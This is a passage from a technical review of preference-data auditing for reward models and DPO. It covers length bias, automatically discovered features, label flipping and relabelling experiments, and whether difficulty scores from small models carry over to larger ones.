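The WebGPT row suggests that a threshold can miss an artifact that strongly affects the reward model. A rule based only on which response is longer is right 55.7% of the time. Applied with constant confidence, it provides about 0.009 bits, which would just fail the applicability test. The actual test might give a higher value, because the model could also use the size of the length difference. Despite this low estimate, the reward model trained on these data followed length more closely than either of the others. An artifact that is weak in the data can still dominate what the model learns if little else in the data is easy to learn.

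Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs. After each epoch, they recorded the model's confidence in every training pair, which is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. They averaged each pair's confidence over epochs two to five, because the first epoch was noisy, and grouped the pairs by average confidence. In each group, they counted how often the chosen response was the longer one.

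Most pairs had a confidence close to zero, so the model had learned little about them. Among the rest, the share of pairs with a longer chosen response rose steadily with confidence. The longer response was the chosen one in most of the pairs that the model got right with high confidence. In the great majority of those it got wrong with high confidence, the shorter response was chosen but the model scored the longer one higher. These errors remained even after the model had trained on the same pairs several times. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs has too much influence on training.

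If a proxy has learned to favor longer responses, an audit that deletes the pairs it gets badly wrong will remove many of the best counterexamples and leave the data more biased. Deleting the easy pairs doesn't reliably fix this either. When Singhal and colleagues trained on only the half or so of WebGPT with low confidence, the correlation with length fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. Adding pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt lowered the correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy.

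The length bias carried over to the language models trained against these rewards. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but only 2% of that gain remained among responses of similar length. The figures were 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. A model trained on a reward based only on length won 56% of simulated comparisons with the original language model on WebGPT, against 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The judges were other language models, which may themselves favour long answers.

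Length doesn't dominate every kind of preference data. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where a short refusal is often the harmless choice, and the model's scores correlated with length at about −0.3.

### When is a predictive feature an artifact?

None of these results proves that length is an artifact, meaning a feature that predicts the label only because of how people collected the data. A longer answer may contain more information, and Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate thing to reward. A Reddit user who upvotes a comment with three working solutions over a comment with one is not making a mistake, but T5-base would treat the vote as a preference for the longer comment. The tests measure how well a feature predicts the label, and useful detail and padding can predict it equally well.

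In the balancing experiment, rewards on RLCD still correlated with length at 0.62 even though longer responses no longer won more often than shorter ones. The model must have been rewarding something that tends to come with length, perhaps detail. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but accuracy fell almost to chance. Either the reward model had learned little apart from length, or balancing left too little data for it to learn more.

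A more direct approach is to change the feature and leave the content alone. If a model scores an answer higher after it has been padded, but annotators don't prefer the padded version, the model has learned to reward length when the annotators did not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests reward models and language-model judges for such biases. The models favoured the more structured response in 89.5% of cases and the more verbose one in 60.1%. Their miscalibration rate, which measures how often their choices differ from people's, was above 50% for vague answers and for jargon. The paper traces the biases to imbalances between chosen and rejected responses in widely used training data. To reduce them, it adds pairs in which the altered response is marked as rejected, so that the feature no longer predicts the label.

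Such experiments need people to judge the altered responses, which costs much more than retraining T5-base, so it makes sense to run the cheaper tests first and collect human judgements only for features that pass. But developers can only test features they think of, and few people would have thought to test whether annotators dislike environmental advice.

### Finding features that nobody named

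That example comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. Their method looks for features in the data without being given a list, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that learns to describe each input as a combination of a few features from a fixed set, and to rebuild the input from that description. It works in four steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two responses differ.
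2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. The researchers allow 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
3. Show a large language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, and ask it to describe the difference in words. A second language model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. If its answers don't correlate significantly with the feature, discard the feature.
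4. Estimate how well each remaining feature predicts the label, after allowing for length.

The last step uses this formula:

Pr(y = 1) = σ( α + β_j z_j + γ ℓ_Δ )

Here y = 1 means that the annotator chose response A, z_j is the strength of feature j in the pair, ℓ_Δ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The coefficient β_j measures what feature j contributes when the length difference is held fixed. Movva and colleagues convert β_j into a change in win rate, the predicted chance that annotators choose the response with the feature.

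The first three steps don't use the labels, so before paying annotators, a developer can run them to see how the responses differ. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the labels can't show whether people prefer informal answers.

In SHP's Reddit data, offering anecdotes and encouragement instead of practical guidance raised a response's win rate by 10 percentage points, and informal language raised it by 7. This supports the earlier worry that an upvote isn't a judgement of helpfulness. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points, so a model trained on these data could learn to sound certain. On LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, and the answer that beat the refusal was often toxic.

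The environmental example is from Community Alignment, a dataset about differences in values, where an emphasis on sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. Most of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, so annotators were probably right to reject those answers. But a model trained on these pairs could learn to avoid the topic even when somebody asks about it.

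The features also summarize the labels reasonably well. Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predicted the labels using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672 across the datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Reward models with 8 billion parameters did about as well as the 3-billion one. At least one of a pair's four active features matched the annotator's written reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

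The gap between 0.672 and 0.766 shows that the reward model uses information that the features don't capture. Some of that information may be factual. Embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, so the researchers removed mathematics, coding and other questions with a right answer. The method would not help with the election pair, where the deciding factor is the number of electors. It also uses only the responses, because adding the prompt didn't improve prediction. It could therefore easily miss a preference for short answers to some prompts and long answers to others.

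Movva and colleagues describe their features as correlations because their method does not show that a feature caused anyone's choice. They add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it was the cause, and their relabelling experiment supports this. They flipped the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose by about 37 points, with no loss in general performance.

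Other methods also look for unnamed features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which a developer can read for signs of bias. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts in the text itself. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether a response stays on topic, nine of its ten strongest features involved length and formatting rather than words. On the safety part, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of the associated label by 161. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because refusing is often the right answer to a safety question, but a reward model could score well on this part by favouring apologies without recognizing harm.

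Developers can also look inside the model that learns from the data. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a reward model's internal activity and ranks features by how differently they respond to chosen and rejected answers in safety data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds the autoencoder into reward models based on 3- and 8-billion-parameter language models. Each reward is then a weighted sum of features, r = Σ z_i w_i, so developers can see which features raised a response's score.

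In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze language models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and used UltraFeedback to train a small add-on that could only turn the models' internal features up or down. Then they switched off its control over one group of features at a time. At 2 billion parameters, losing control over style features, such as list formatting and punctuation, raised the preference loss from 2.58 to 5.12. Losing control over features for concepts such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63. At 9 billion, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without style and to 2.67 without the concepts. Per feature, style mattered nearly 37 times as much as the concepts in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one.

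A small proxy would therefore have shown the right direction here but greatly exaggerated the size of the problem. The comparison is loose, because the two models have different internal features and an automatic classifier sorted those features into the two groups with only moderate accuracy. The add-on also reduced the larger model's score on a school mathematics test from 76% to zero, so it is a poor imitation of ordinary preference training.

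Discovered features need the same scrutiny as named ones, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) includes a useful check. It proposes candidate biases in a trained reward model, filters them with counterfactual examples, and arrives at six that are more specific than "length" or "confidence". It then fine-tunes three reward models on data designed to counter these biases, and all three improve on two benchmarks of bias and reward hacking. To control for the effect of extra training, it compares these results with fine-tuning on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

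## When a small model gets a pair wrong, is the label at fault?

An audit that scores individual pairs lists the ones the small model gets wrong. The developer can flip their labels, drop the pairs or leave them alone, and the right choice depends on why the model gets them wrong.

A small model can get a pair wrong for four main reasons. The label may be wrong. Annotators may have judged similar prompts in contradictory ways, so that no consistent rule fits all the labels. The two responses may differ so subtly that the label is close to random. Or the label may be right and the model too weak to predict it. What we should expect to happen next depends on which explanation is correct.

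| Explanation | If the developer flips the label | If the developer drops the pair | If a larger model reads the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The target improves, because the pair now teaches the right lesson | The target improves, but probably less | It still disagrees with the label |
| Contradictory labelling | The target improves only if the flipped label was the one that broke the usual pattern | The same | It may memorize both labels, but no rule predicts new ones |
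| Subtle difference | Little changes if the responses are equally good | Little changes | It does better only if there is a real difference to find |
| Weak model | The target gets worse | A weak target may improve, but a strong one loses useful data | It agrees with the label |

A real list will contain all four kinds of pair, which matters most when flipping labels. If a share m of the labels in a group is wrong, flipping the whole group leaves a share 1 − m wrong, so flipping reduces errors only if more than half of the labels were wrong.

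### Flipping the hardest 40% did not help

Gao and colleagues tested the wrong-label explanation on Argilla-7k, a curated dataset of about 7,000 preference pairs. They ranked the pairs by validation loss and trained Mistral-7B on them with DPO, from easiest to hardest. The model's answers got worse once training reached the hard pairs. They then flipped the labels of the hardest 40% and trained again, but the decline remained. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch didn't prevent it either, so an abrupt change in the data was probably not the cause. Raising or lowering the learning rate also didn't prevent the decline.

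They conclude that label noise is not the main reason why hard pairs do harm. But flipping the labels of the hardest 40% only rules out that most of them were wrong. A quarter could have been wrong, and flipping the whole group would still have made things worse. If the scoring models had roughly typical accuracy, the group also included pairs they got right. With a reward accuracy of 70%, for example, the models would agree with the recorded label on a quarter of the group, so the flip would have reversed labels that nobody had reason to doubt.

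A more selective repair of UltraFeedback also achieved little. It flipped only the labels that ArmoRM, an independent reward model, selected. The table compares this repair with ordinary DPO and with DPO on only the half of the pairs with the lowest validation loss. The scores come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4-Turbo's answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

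| Training data from UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B win rate | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B win rate | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| All pairs, some labels flipped by ArmoRM | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Dropping the harder half raised the win rate by about 16 points for Mistral-7B and 10 for Llama-3-8B. With length controlled, the gains were 12 and 7 points, so some of the improvement came from longer answers, a tendency that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They also took the figures for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. However, dropping the hard pairs also helped in their own matched runs on four models. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly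 from leaving out the hard pairs, not from the order of training.

The researchers also read a few of the pairs. Around the 60% mark of the ranking, where performance began to fall, the labels were right but the tasks were difficult. One asked for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. This supports the weak-model explanation, as does their finding that larger models could use more of the hard pairs.

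Of the three hardest pairs that they print, however, they judge two mislabelled. In one, the user asks for punctuation in a travel headline. The rejected response supplies it, while the chosen one adds a long description of the route. Some labels also seem to contradict each other. In the easiest pairs, the rejected responses are full of giggling and bouncing, but in one of the hardest, the chosen response is similarly effusive. Three pairs from each part of the ranking are too few to estimate how common each problem is.

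Dropping hard but correctly labeled pairs can make the model lose a skill. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after DPO on all of UltraFeedback but only 14.5% after DPO on the easiest half. Keeping 60% of the pairs brought the score back to 28.6%. Some of the drop came from formatting, because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational form that the test doesn't accept. The other three models lost between 1 and 6 points.

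### Flipping the lowest fifth did help

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the same pairs in a different order. They then scored every pair by its average reward difference:

μ = (1/10) Σ [ r_m(x, y_w) − r_m(x, y_l) ]

Here r_m is the reward from model m, and the sum runs over the ten models. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, although all ten models had trained on those pairs.

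The researchers sorted the pairs by this score, divided them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on held-out labels. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the rest learned useful preferences. When the researchers flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths, those pairs became useful too.

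Flipping the labels adds less evidence than it seems to. A reward model learns only from differences between rewards, so training on flipped labels should give roughly the same rewards with the opposite sign. If a group of labels leads to an accuracy of 40%, the flipped labels should lead to about 60%. The experiment shows that the lowest fifth follows the opposite pattern to the rest. The selection almost guarantees this, because it picks the pairs that contradict what ten models learned from the whole dataset. If the models had a length bias like the one Singhal and colleagues found, this group would contain many pairs in which the shorter answer rightly won, and flipping their labels would make the bias worse.

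Relabelling provides better evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set and compared its choices with the original labels in groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the labels in the lowest-scoring group, 54% where the score was close to zero, and 96% in the highest-scoring group. Most labels in the lowest group are therefore probably wrong, although GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases. The pairs near zero fit the explanation that the difference between the responses is too subtle. In one, a user wants help with a running routine, and both responses just ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind.

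Flipping labels in the full training set also helped. In reinforcement learning, the language model drifted from its starting point more steadily when the reward model was trained on the repaired labels. A GPT-4 judge found clear improvements in answers to harmful prompts and smaller improvements in answers to other prompts. However, the unrepaired reward model scored higher on the original validation labels, so a developer who checked only those labels would have rejected the repair. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher score to overfitting to errors that the training and validation sets share.

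Several differences between the two studies could explain why one flip worked and the other failed. The most obvious is the size of the group flipped, which could produce both results even on the same dataset. Suppose that 60% of the labels in the hardest fifth of a dataset are wrong, and 25% in the next fifth. Flipping only the hardest fifth lowers the error rate across both fifths from 42.5% to 32.5%, but flipping both raises it to 57.5%.

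The datasets also differ. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers, whereas Argilla-7k had already been filtered for quality, so it probably had fewer wrong labels to fix. The scores differ in meaning too. Wang and colleagues scored pairs that the models had trained on, so a negative score means that the models still scored the rejected response above the chosen one after training on that label. Validation loss comes from models that hadn't trained on the label, so it can also be high because they hadn't learned enough to predict it.

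Finally, one of the two studies trained reward models and mostly measured how well they predicted labels, while the other used DPO and measured the quality of new answers. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most. The size of the group probably matters a lot, because in HH-RLHF the second-lowest fifth was already close to random and flipping it would have gained nothing.

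### Comparing each pair with its neighbours

Contradictory labelling is hard to find by scoring each pair alone, since a label can look plausible until one sees how annotators treated similar prompts. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, look for such cases by placing one pair in the prompt before asking the model about another. (The Shapley value is a way of dividing credit among the members of a group, and the method approximates it for training examples.) On HH-RLHF it works as follows:

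1. Convert every prompt into an embedding and find the 15 most similar prompts in the dataset.
2. Show the model a conversation with both responses, in random order, and record the log-probability that it gives to the response the annotator chose.
3. Repeat this with one of the neighbouring pairs and its label at the start of the prompt, and record the change.
4. Average the change over the 15 neighbours, then compare this average with those of the neighbours themselves, since some topics produce larger changes than others.
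5. Flag the pairs with the most extreme results in either direction. Give each flagged pair, along with the neighbour that lowered its probability most, to a larger language model that decides whether either label is wrong.

The change in the third step is

ΔLL(i, j) = log P(y_i | x_j, y_j, x_i) − log P(y_i | x_i)

where x_i is the conversation with its two responses, y_i is the recorded choice, and x_j and y_j are the same for the neighbour. A strongly negative value means that the neighbour's label makes this one less plausible.

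In one flagged pair from the test set, a user has had a few drinks and wonders whether it is safe to drive. The chosen response suggests trying to drive as a test, while the rejected one recommends a bus or an Uber. In the neighbouring pair, a user wants to cheat their way out of a drink-driving charge, and the annotator chose the refusal.

Both extremes contain many errors, for different reasons. At the negative end, the recorded label looks ordinary on its own, with an average log-probability of about −1.8. After the model reads the neighbours, this drops to −3.27, making the label about four times less likely. At the positive end, the label looks very unlikely from the start, at −3.67, and the neighbours make it more likely, but it remains unlikely.

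Song and colleagues flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 training pairs. The arbitrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the cases it judged, which yielded 3,873 flawed records. It found the flagged pair itself at fault in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for pairs picked at random. Flagged pairs were therefore about twice as likely to be at fault as random ones, but most were not at fault. If the rate for random pairs holds for the whole dataset, about 24,000 labels are wrong by the arbitrator's standard, and the audit found roughly one in six of them.

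The method can also check absolute ratings. In HelpSteer2, it flagged responses with the top helpfulness grade that made the model worse at predicting other responses with that grade. The researchers then looked for similar responses with low grades. The arbitrator confirmed 18 of 70 such combinations as contradictions, compared with 4 of 70 in a control group. In one contradiction, two users asked for literature on road-reporting systems. Both responses cited studies that Song and colleagues could not verify, but one response received a 4, the highest grade, and the other received a 1.

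Simple filters that used only the untrained model's probability for each pair, without its neighbours, missed over 99% of the contradictions at the negative end. This is partly because of how the group was defined, since a label that already looks very unlikely has less room to fall. The DPO loss on each pair after 600 training steps ranked contradictions better than the neighbour method did, with an AUC of 0.706 compared with 0.657. Song and colleagues point out that this loss is available only after much of the training that the audit should inform. A developer with a proxy model could get such a loss before training the target, but the study doesn't test whether a much smaller model's loss would be as informative.

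### What happened to the flawed pairs in training

Song and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on the whole dataset and tracked its loss and reward accuracy on different groups of pairs. After 100 steps, all the groups had nearly the same loss. By step 1,200, reward accuracy was 71% on a clean sample and 64% on flagged pairs that the arbitrator had cleared. It was only 41% on the confirmed contradictions, even though these pairs were in the training data. Their loss had risen to 0.95, well above the 0.69 of a model that scores both responses equally.

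If the labels were random, we would expect accuracy close to 50%. An accuracy of 41% means that training on the rest of the data had led the model to prefer the other response. If the model were too weak, we would expect its accuracy on difficult pairs to improve slowly, but its accuracy on these pairs fell.

The confirmed contradictions also differed from the cleared pairs in their gradients, before any difference in loss appeared. A pair's gradient shows which changes to the model would raise or lower its loss. At step 100, when the two groups had the same loss, the direction of the model's next update would increase the loss on 56.7% of the confirmed contradictions, compared with 44.9% of the cleared pairs and 37.0% of the clean ones.

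The weak point is the arbitrator, because it is a language model and may object to the same labels that another language model fails to learn. The researchers collected no new human labels. On the test set, they added two arbitrators from other companies, and all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of the cases. Gemini found 191 errors, but all three agreed on only 38. Three other models, including the one trained with DPO, rejected the human label in 87% to 95% of those 38 cases, compared with about 37% in the whole test set. The unanimous cases are probably real errors, but the total of 3,873 depends on how strict one arbitrator is.

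Repairing the data made only a small difference overall. Song and colleagues flipped 2,890 labels, deleted 974 pairs in which both responses were faulty, and retrained from scratch. Accuracy on the original test labels rose from 68.45% to 68.96%. Deleting nearly all the flagged pairs without asking an arbitrator gave 68.79%. Another run on the repaired data, with an earlier version of the training code, reached only 68.55%, so the gain is hard to distinguish from chance.

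The effect was clearer on 142 test pairs whose labels the arbitrator had reversed. When training continued from a shared checkpoint, with five random seeds for each dataset, the repaired data raised accuracy on these pairs from 68.3% to 71.9%. A modest effect is to be expected, because the repairs changed only about 2.4% of the dataset.

None of these results test whether a small model's audit carries over to a larger model. Song and colleagues scored the pairs with Qwen3.5-9B, the same 9-billion-parameter model they trained with DPO, and they recommend using the target model to score its own training data. When they scored the test set with Gemma3-12B instead, the number of confirmed errors fell from 191 to 152, so the choice of scorer affects what the audit finds even between models of similar size.

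### The case for keeping hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on the hard pairs instead of dropping them. They subtract the implicit reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, and keep only the 10% of pairs with the smallest result.

Qi and colleagues argue that a model learns most from pairs with a small gap in implicit reward, Δr. In DPO, the size of a pair's update is proportional to σ(−Δr). This weight is close to zero when the model already strongly prefers the chosen response, and it rises to 0.5 when the gap is zero. It keeps rising towards 1 as the gap becomes more negative, but they set that case aside as undesirable because the model and the label disagree.

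However, their selection doesn't set it aside. The selection ranks pairs by signed gap, most negative first. If the scoring model ranks the two responses opposite to the label in more than 10% of pairs, the selected tenth contains only such pairs. The argument is also about the model being trained, but the gaps come from a different model. When the target model starts as a copy of its reference model, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5.

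The results are nevertheless more convincing than the argument. The scoring model had 8 billion parameters and had already been preference-trained. The targets were an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with DPO and a 2-billion-parameter reward model, so the scorer was never smaller than the target. The table gives the DPO models' AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
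|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.74% | 15.49% | 16.52% |
| Skywork | 19.38% | 18.57% | 17.54% |
| UltraFeedback | 19.52% | 17.49% | 16.82% |
| RLHFlow | 19.44% | 18.13% | 17.93% |

The selected pairs beat the full dataset every time, but a random tenth also beat it on three of the four datasets, so some of the benefit must come from training on less data. The selected pairs beat random selection by 0.8 to 2.0 points, much less than the gains from keeping UltraFeedback's easiest half. For reward models, the selected tenth beat a random tenth on all four datasets but did worse than the full data on three.

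Qi and colleagues also report beating a method they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but the method they describe uses policy margins and reward-model uncertainty, not validation loss. They limited it to 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues kept half and warned that keeping a very small share leaves only the simplest pairs, so this comparison doesn't settle the dispute.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, call a pair difficult if the language model that rated the two responses gave them similar scores. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, the results got worse as the pairs got harder. A likely reason is that two similar responses share much of their content, so when DPO makes the rejected response less probable, it can make the chosen one less probable too.

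They keep these pairs but change the loss. The model first trains with DPO on the easy pairs. It then trains on the 7,387 pairs with a rating difference below 0.5, about 12% of UltraFeedback, but learns only to reproduce the chosen response, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This makes sense for near-ties. If both responses are good, the pair is a poor comparison, but either response is a good example, so a wrong label does little harm.

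With Llama-3-8B, the mixed method had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO and 8.9% for training on the easiest pairs, which Gao and colleagues call Selective DPO. But on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the mixed method scored 16.6%, below the other two at 20.4% and 20.5%. It is also sensitive to its threshold, and treating half of the dataset as difficult reduced the length-controlled win rate to 3.8%. Supervised training on the chosen responses from easy pairs might have helped just as much, since the supervised loss never uses the rejected response.

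The same experiments independently tested Selective DPO, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the results were mixed. On UltraFeedback, Selective DPO raised Llama-3-8B's plain win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, a larger gain than Gao and colleagues had measured, but the length-controlled rate fell slightly. On Argilla-7k, it lowered the plain rate from 12.2% to 5.2%. With a version of Llama-3-8B that had already learned to follow instructions, the rate fell from 20.3% to 1.1%, a drop so large that the training settings may have caused it. Dropping hard pairs therefore helps less reliably than the first results suggested, especially when the comparison controls for answer length.

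### Can the results be reconciled?

Pang and colleagues agree with Gao and colleagues that hard pairs can do harm under DPO. They disagree only about whether to discard those pairs or use them in another way. The results of Qi and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this view, because they also used DPO on UltraFeedback with a target model of similar size, yet training on pairs from the hard end of their ranking worked better than training on randomly selected pairs.

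Part of the explanation may be that the three studies rank pairs by different measures. Validation loss comes from models trained on half of the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair that remains difficult after the model has learned what these annotators usually want. The scoring model used by Qi and colleagues learned its preferences from other data, so a negative gap could mean that this dataset's annotators wanted something the scoring model hadn't learned but the target model might learn easily. The rating difference used by Pang and colleagues depends on how similar in quality the responses seemed to a judge, regardless of the target model's abilities.

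These measures may pick out different pairs. When Gao and colleagues divided a dataset into easy, medium and difficult pairs by validation loss, the differences in GPT-4's ratings overlapped heavily across the three groups. A direct test would rank one dataset by all three measures and train the same target model on equal numbers of pairs from each end of each ranking. Without such a test, a rule such as "drop the hardest half" applies at most to the score and training method that produced it, so a developer who changes either has to recheck it.

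## Does a pair that is hard for a small model stay hard for a larger one?

A developer who scores pairs with a small model assumes that a larger model would score them similarly. This requires both models to rank the pairs in roughly the same order of difficulty, which rank correlation measures. They must also have the same cut-off, the point in the ranking beyond which training on the pairs does more harm than good. The cut-offs can differ even when the rankings agree, because a larger model may be able to learn from correctly labelled pairs that only harm a smaller one.

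### Filtering data for Mistral-7B with T5-base

In the most direct test, Zhang and colleagues scored preference pairs with T5-base, dropped every pair with a negative PVI, and trained Mistral-7B on the rest with DPO. Mistral-7B is roughly 30 times as large as T5-base, which has about 220 million parameters. The held-out test pairs were unfiltered, so the filter couldn't raise the scores just by making the test easier.

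| Dataset | Pairs removed | Pairs left | Reward accuracy | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | None | 43,000 | 72.74% | 60.42% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Negative PVI | 35,000 | 73.53% | 64.63% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Random | 35,000 | 71.40% | 60.72% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 61,000 | 72.35% | 55.05% |
| UltraFeedback | Negative PVI | 34,000 | 71.00% | 55.50% |

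On the harmlessness data, the filter raised reward accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random lowered it by 1.3. These differences are small. With a test set of 2,000 pairs, for example, the choice of test pairs alone would give each accuracy a standard error of about 1 point. Zhang and colleagues report one result per setting, without repeated runs or error bars, so a different random seed might have turned the 0.8-point gain into a loss.

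The 4.2-point gain in preference accuracy is harder to dismiss. This is the share of pairs on which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, ignoring the reference model. The definition of the implicit reward connects it to reward accuracy:

log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) = Δr/β + log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)

Δr is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Reward accuracy only requires Δr to be positive, but preference accuracy requires training to overcome the reference model's initial preference, which is often for the shorter response because every extra token lowers a response's probability. The filter may therefore have helped mainly by letting training move the model further in a direction it had already learned, with fewer contradictory pairs to counteract the change.

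If the scores came from the binary task with balanced labels, the number of pairs removed implies that T5-base was right about roughly 81% of the pairs. Mistral-7B reached only 73% on held-out pairs. The comparison is loose because DPO doesn't train a dedicated classifier, but it would be surprising if a model 30 times smaller were that much better at predicting new labels. T5-base may have scored pairs it had trained on. If so, the filter removed labels that T5-base couldn't fit even after seeing them, which are more likely to be wrong than labels it merely failed to predict.

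On UltraFeedback, dropping 27,000 pairs lowered reward accuracy by 1.35 points and barely changed preference accuracy. Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to train on about half the data with little loss of accuracy. But they didn't train on a random 34,000 pairs for comparison, so the result doesn't show that T5-base's selection was better than a random one. Another of their filters removed only the 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose non-English text was least informative, yet reward accuracy fell slightly further, to 70.70%. Since removing a third as many pairs lowered accuracy at least as much, differences of this size may be mostly noise.

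A further experiment on UltraFeedback gives better evidence about the order. The researchers sorted the pairs by their PVI under T5-base, divided them into five groups of about 12,000, and trained Mistral-7B on each group separately. The lowest-PVI group produced the worst reward accuracy, and the middle and upper-middle groups produced the best. The groups were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. T5-base's ranking contained some information about which pairs were useful for training Mistral-7B, even though T5-base could extract only 0.0247 bits from the dataset.

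The same experiment suggests that zero was a poor cut-off. Dropping all pairs with a negative PVI removed 44% of the dataset, including the two lowest groups and about a fifth of the middle group. The middle group contained some of the most useful pairs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learnability as measured by T5-base carries over to larger models like Mistral-7B. Their results support only the narrower claim that T5-base can pick out a group of pairs that a much larger model can do without. They didn't score the pairs with Mistral-7B, so they can't show that the same pairs are hard for both models. If T5-base mostly found wrong labels in the harmlessness data, its success there is also weak evidence about pairs with correct labels that are hard to learn.

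### Do different models rank examples alike?

A direct comparison would score the same examples with two models and correlate the scores. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* does this for four small language models, but on text classification rather than preference data. The PVI scores of any two models correlated at more than 0.80 on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, but only at 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical.

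The paper attributes the lower figures to noise, because CoLA has less usable information than SNLI. A standard formula for correlations between noisy measurements shows how large this effect can be:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_A × R_B)

R_A is the correlation between the scores from two runs of model A, R_B is the same for model B, and r_true is the correlation between the models without noise. Two runs of BERT-base on SNLI correlate at about 0.89. If the other models are equally stable, an observed correlation of 0.80 implies a true one of 0.90, so nearly the same examples are hard for these models. If two runs of the same model correlated at only 0.50, even perfect agreement between models would produce an observed correlation of only 0.50.

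With preference data, a low correlation between a proxy and its target could therefore mean that different pairs are hard for the two models, or just that both scores are noisy. A developer would need at least two runs of each model to tell which. Averaging over runs also reduces the noise. If single runs of the same model correlate at 0.50, averages over six runs should correlate at about 0.86.

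Training length also affects the scores. For all four models, SNLI scores after one epoch correlated with scores after ten epochs at only about 0.75 to 0.77, which is lower than the correlation between different models. A proxy trained for too long could therefore score examples differently from the target for reasons unrelated to size. However, SNLI examples on which human annotators agreed more also had higher PVI on average, so some of the difficulty comes from the examples rather than from any particular model.

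The four models were similar in size and design, so we can infer little from these correlations about a gap as large as the one between T5-base and Mistral-7B. Gao and colleagues report that models of 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 UltraFeedback preference pairs in a consistent order, both across models and across runs. But their correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 are between two measures of difficulty, not between two models. The models also came from different families, so a difference between two of them wouldn't necessarily be due to size.

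In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. After DPO training, they calculated each pair's implicit reward margin, Δr. They describe the two models' margins as strongly correlated on UltraFeedback and two other datasets, but they show this in scatter plots and give no coefficient. The 3-billion-parameter model's margins correlated only weakly with those of Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Skywork-Reward was trained on different preference data, so a proxy's training data may affect its ranking of pairs more than its size does, at least over this range of sizes.

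### Larger models can use more of the hard pairs

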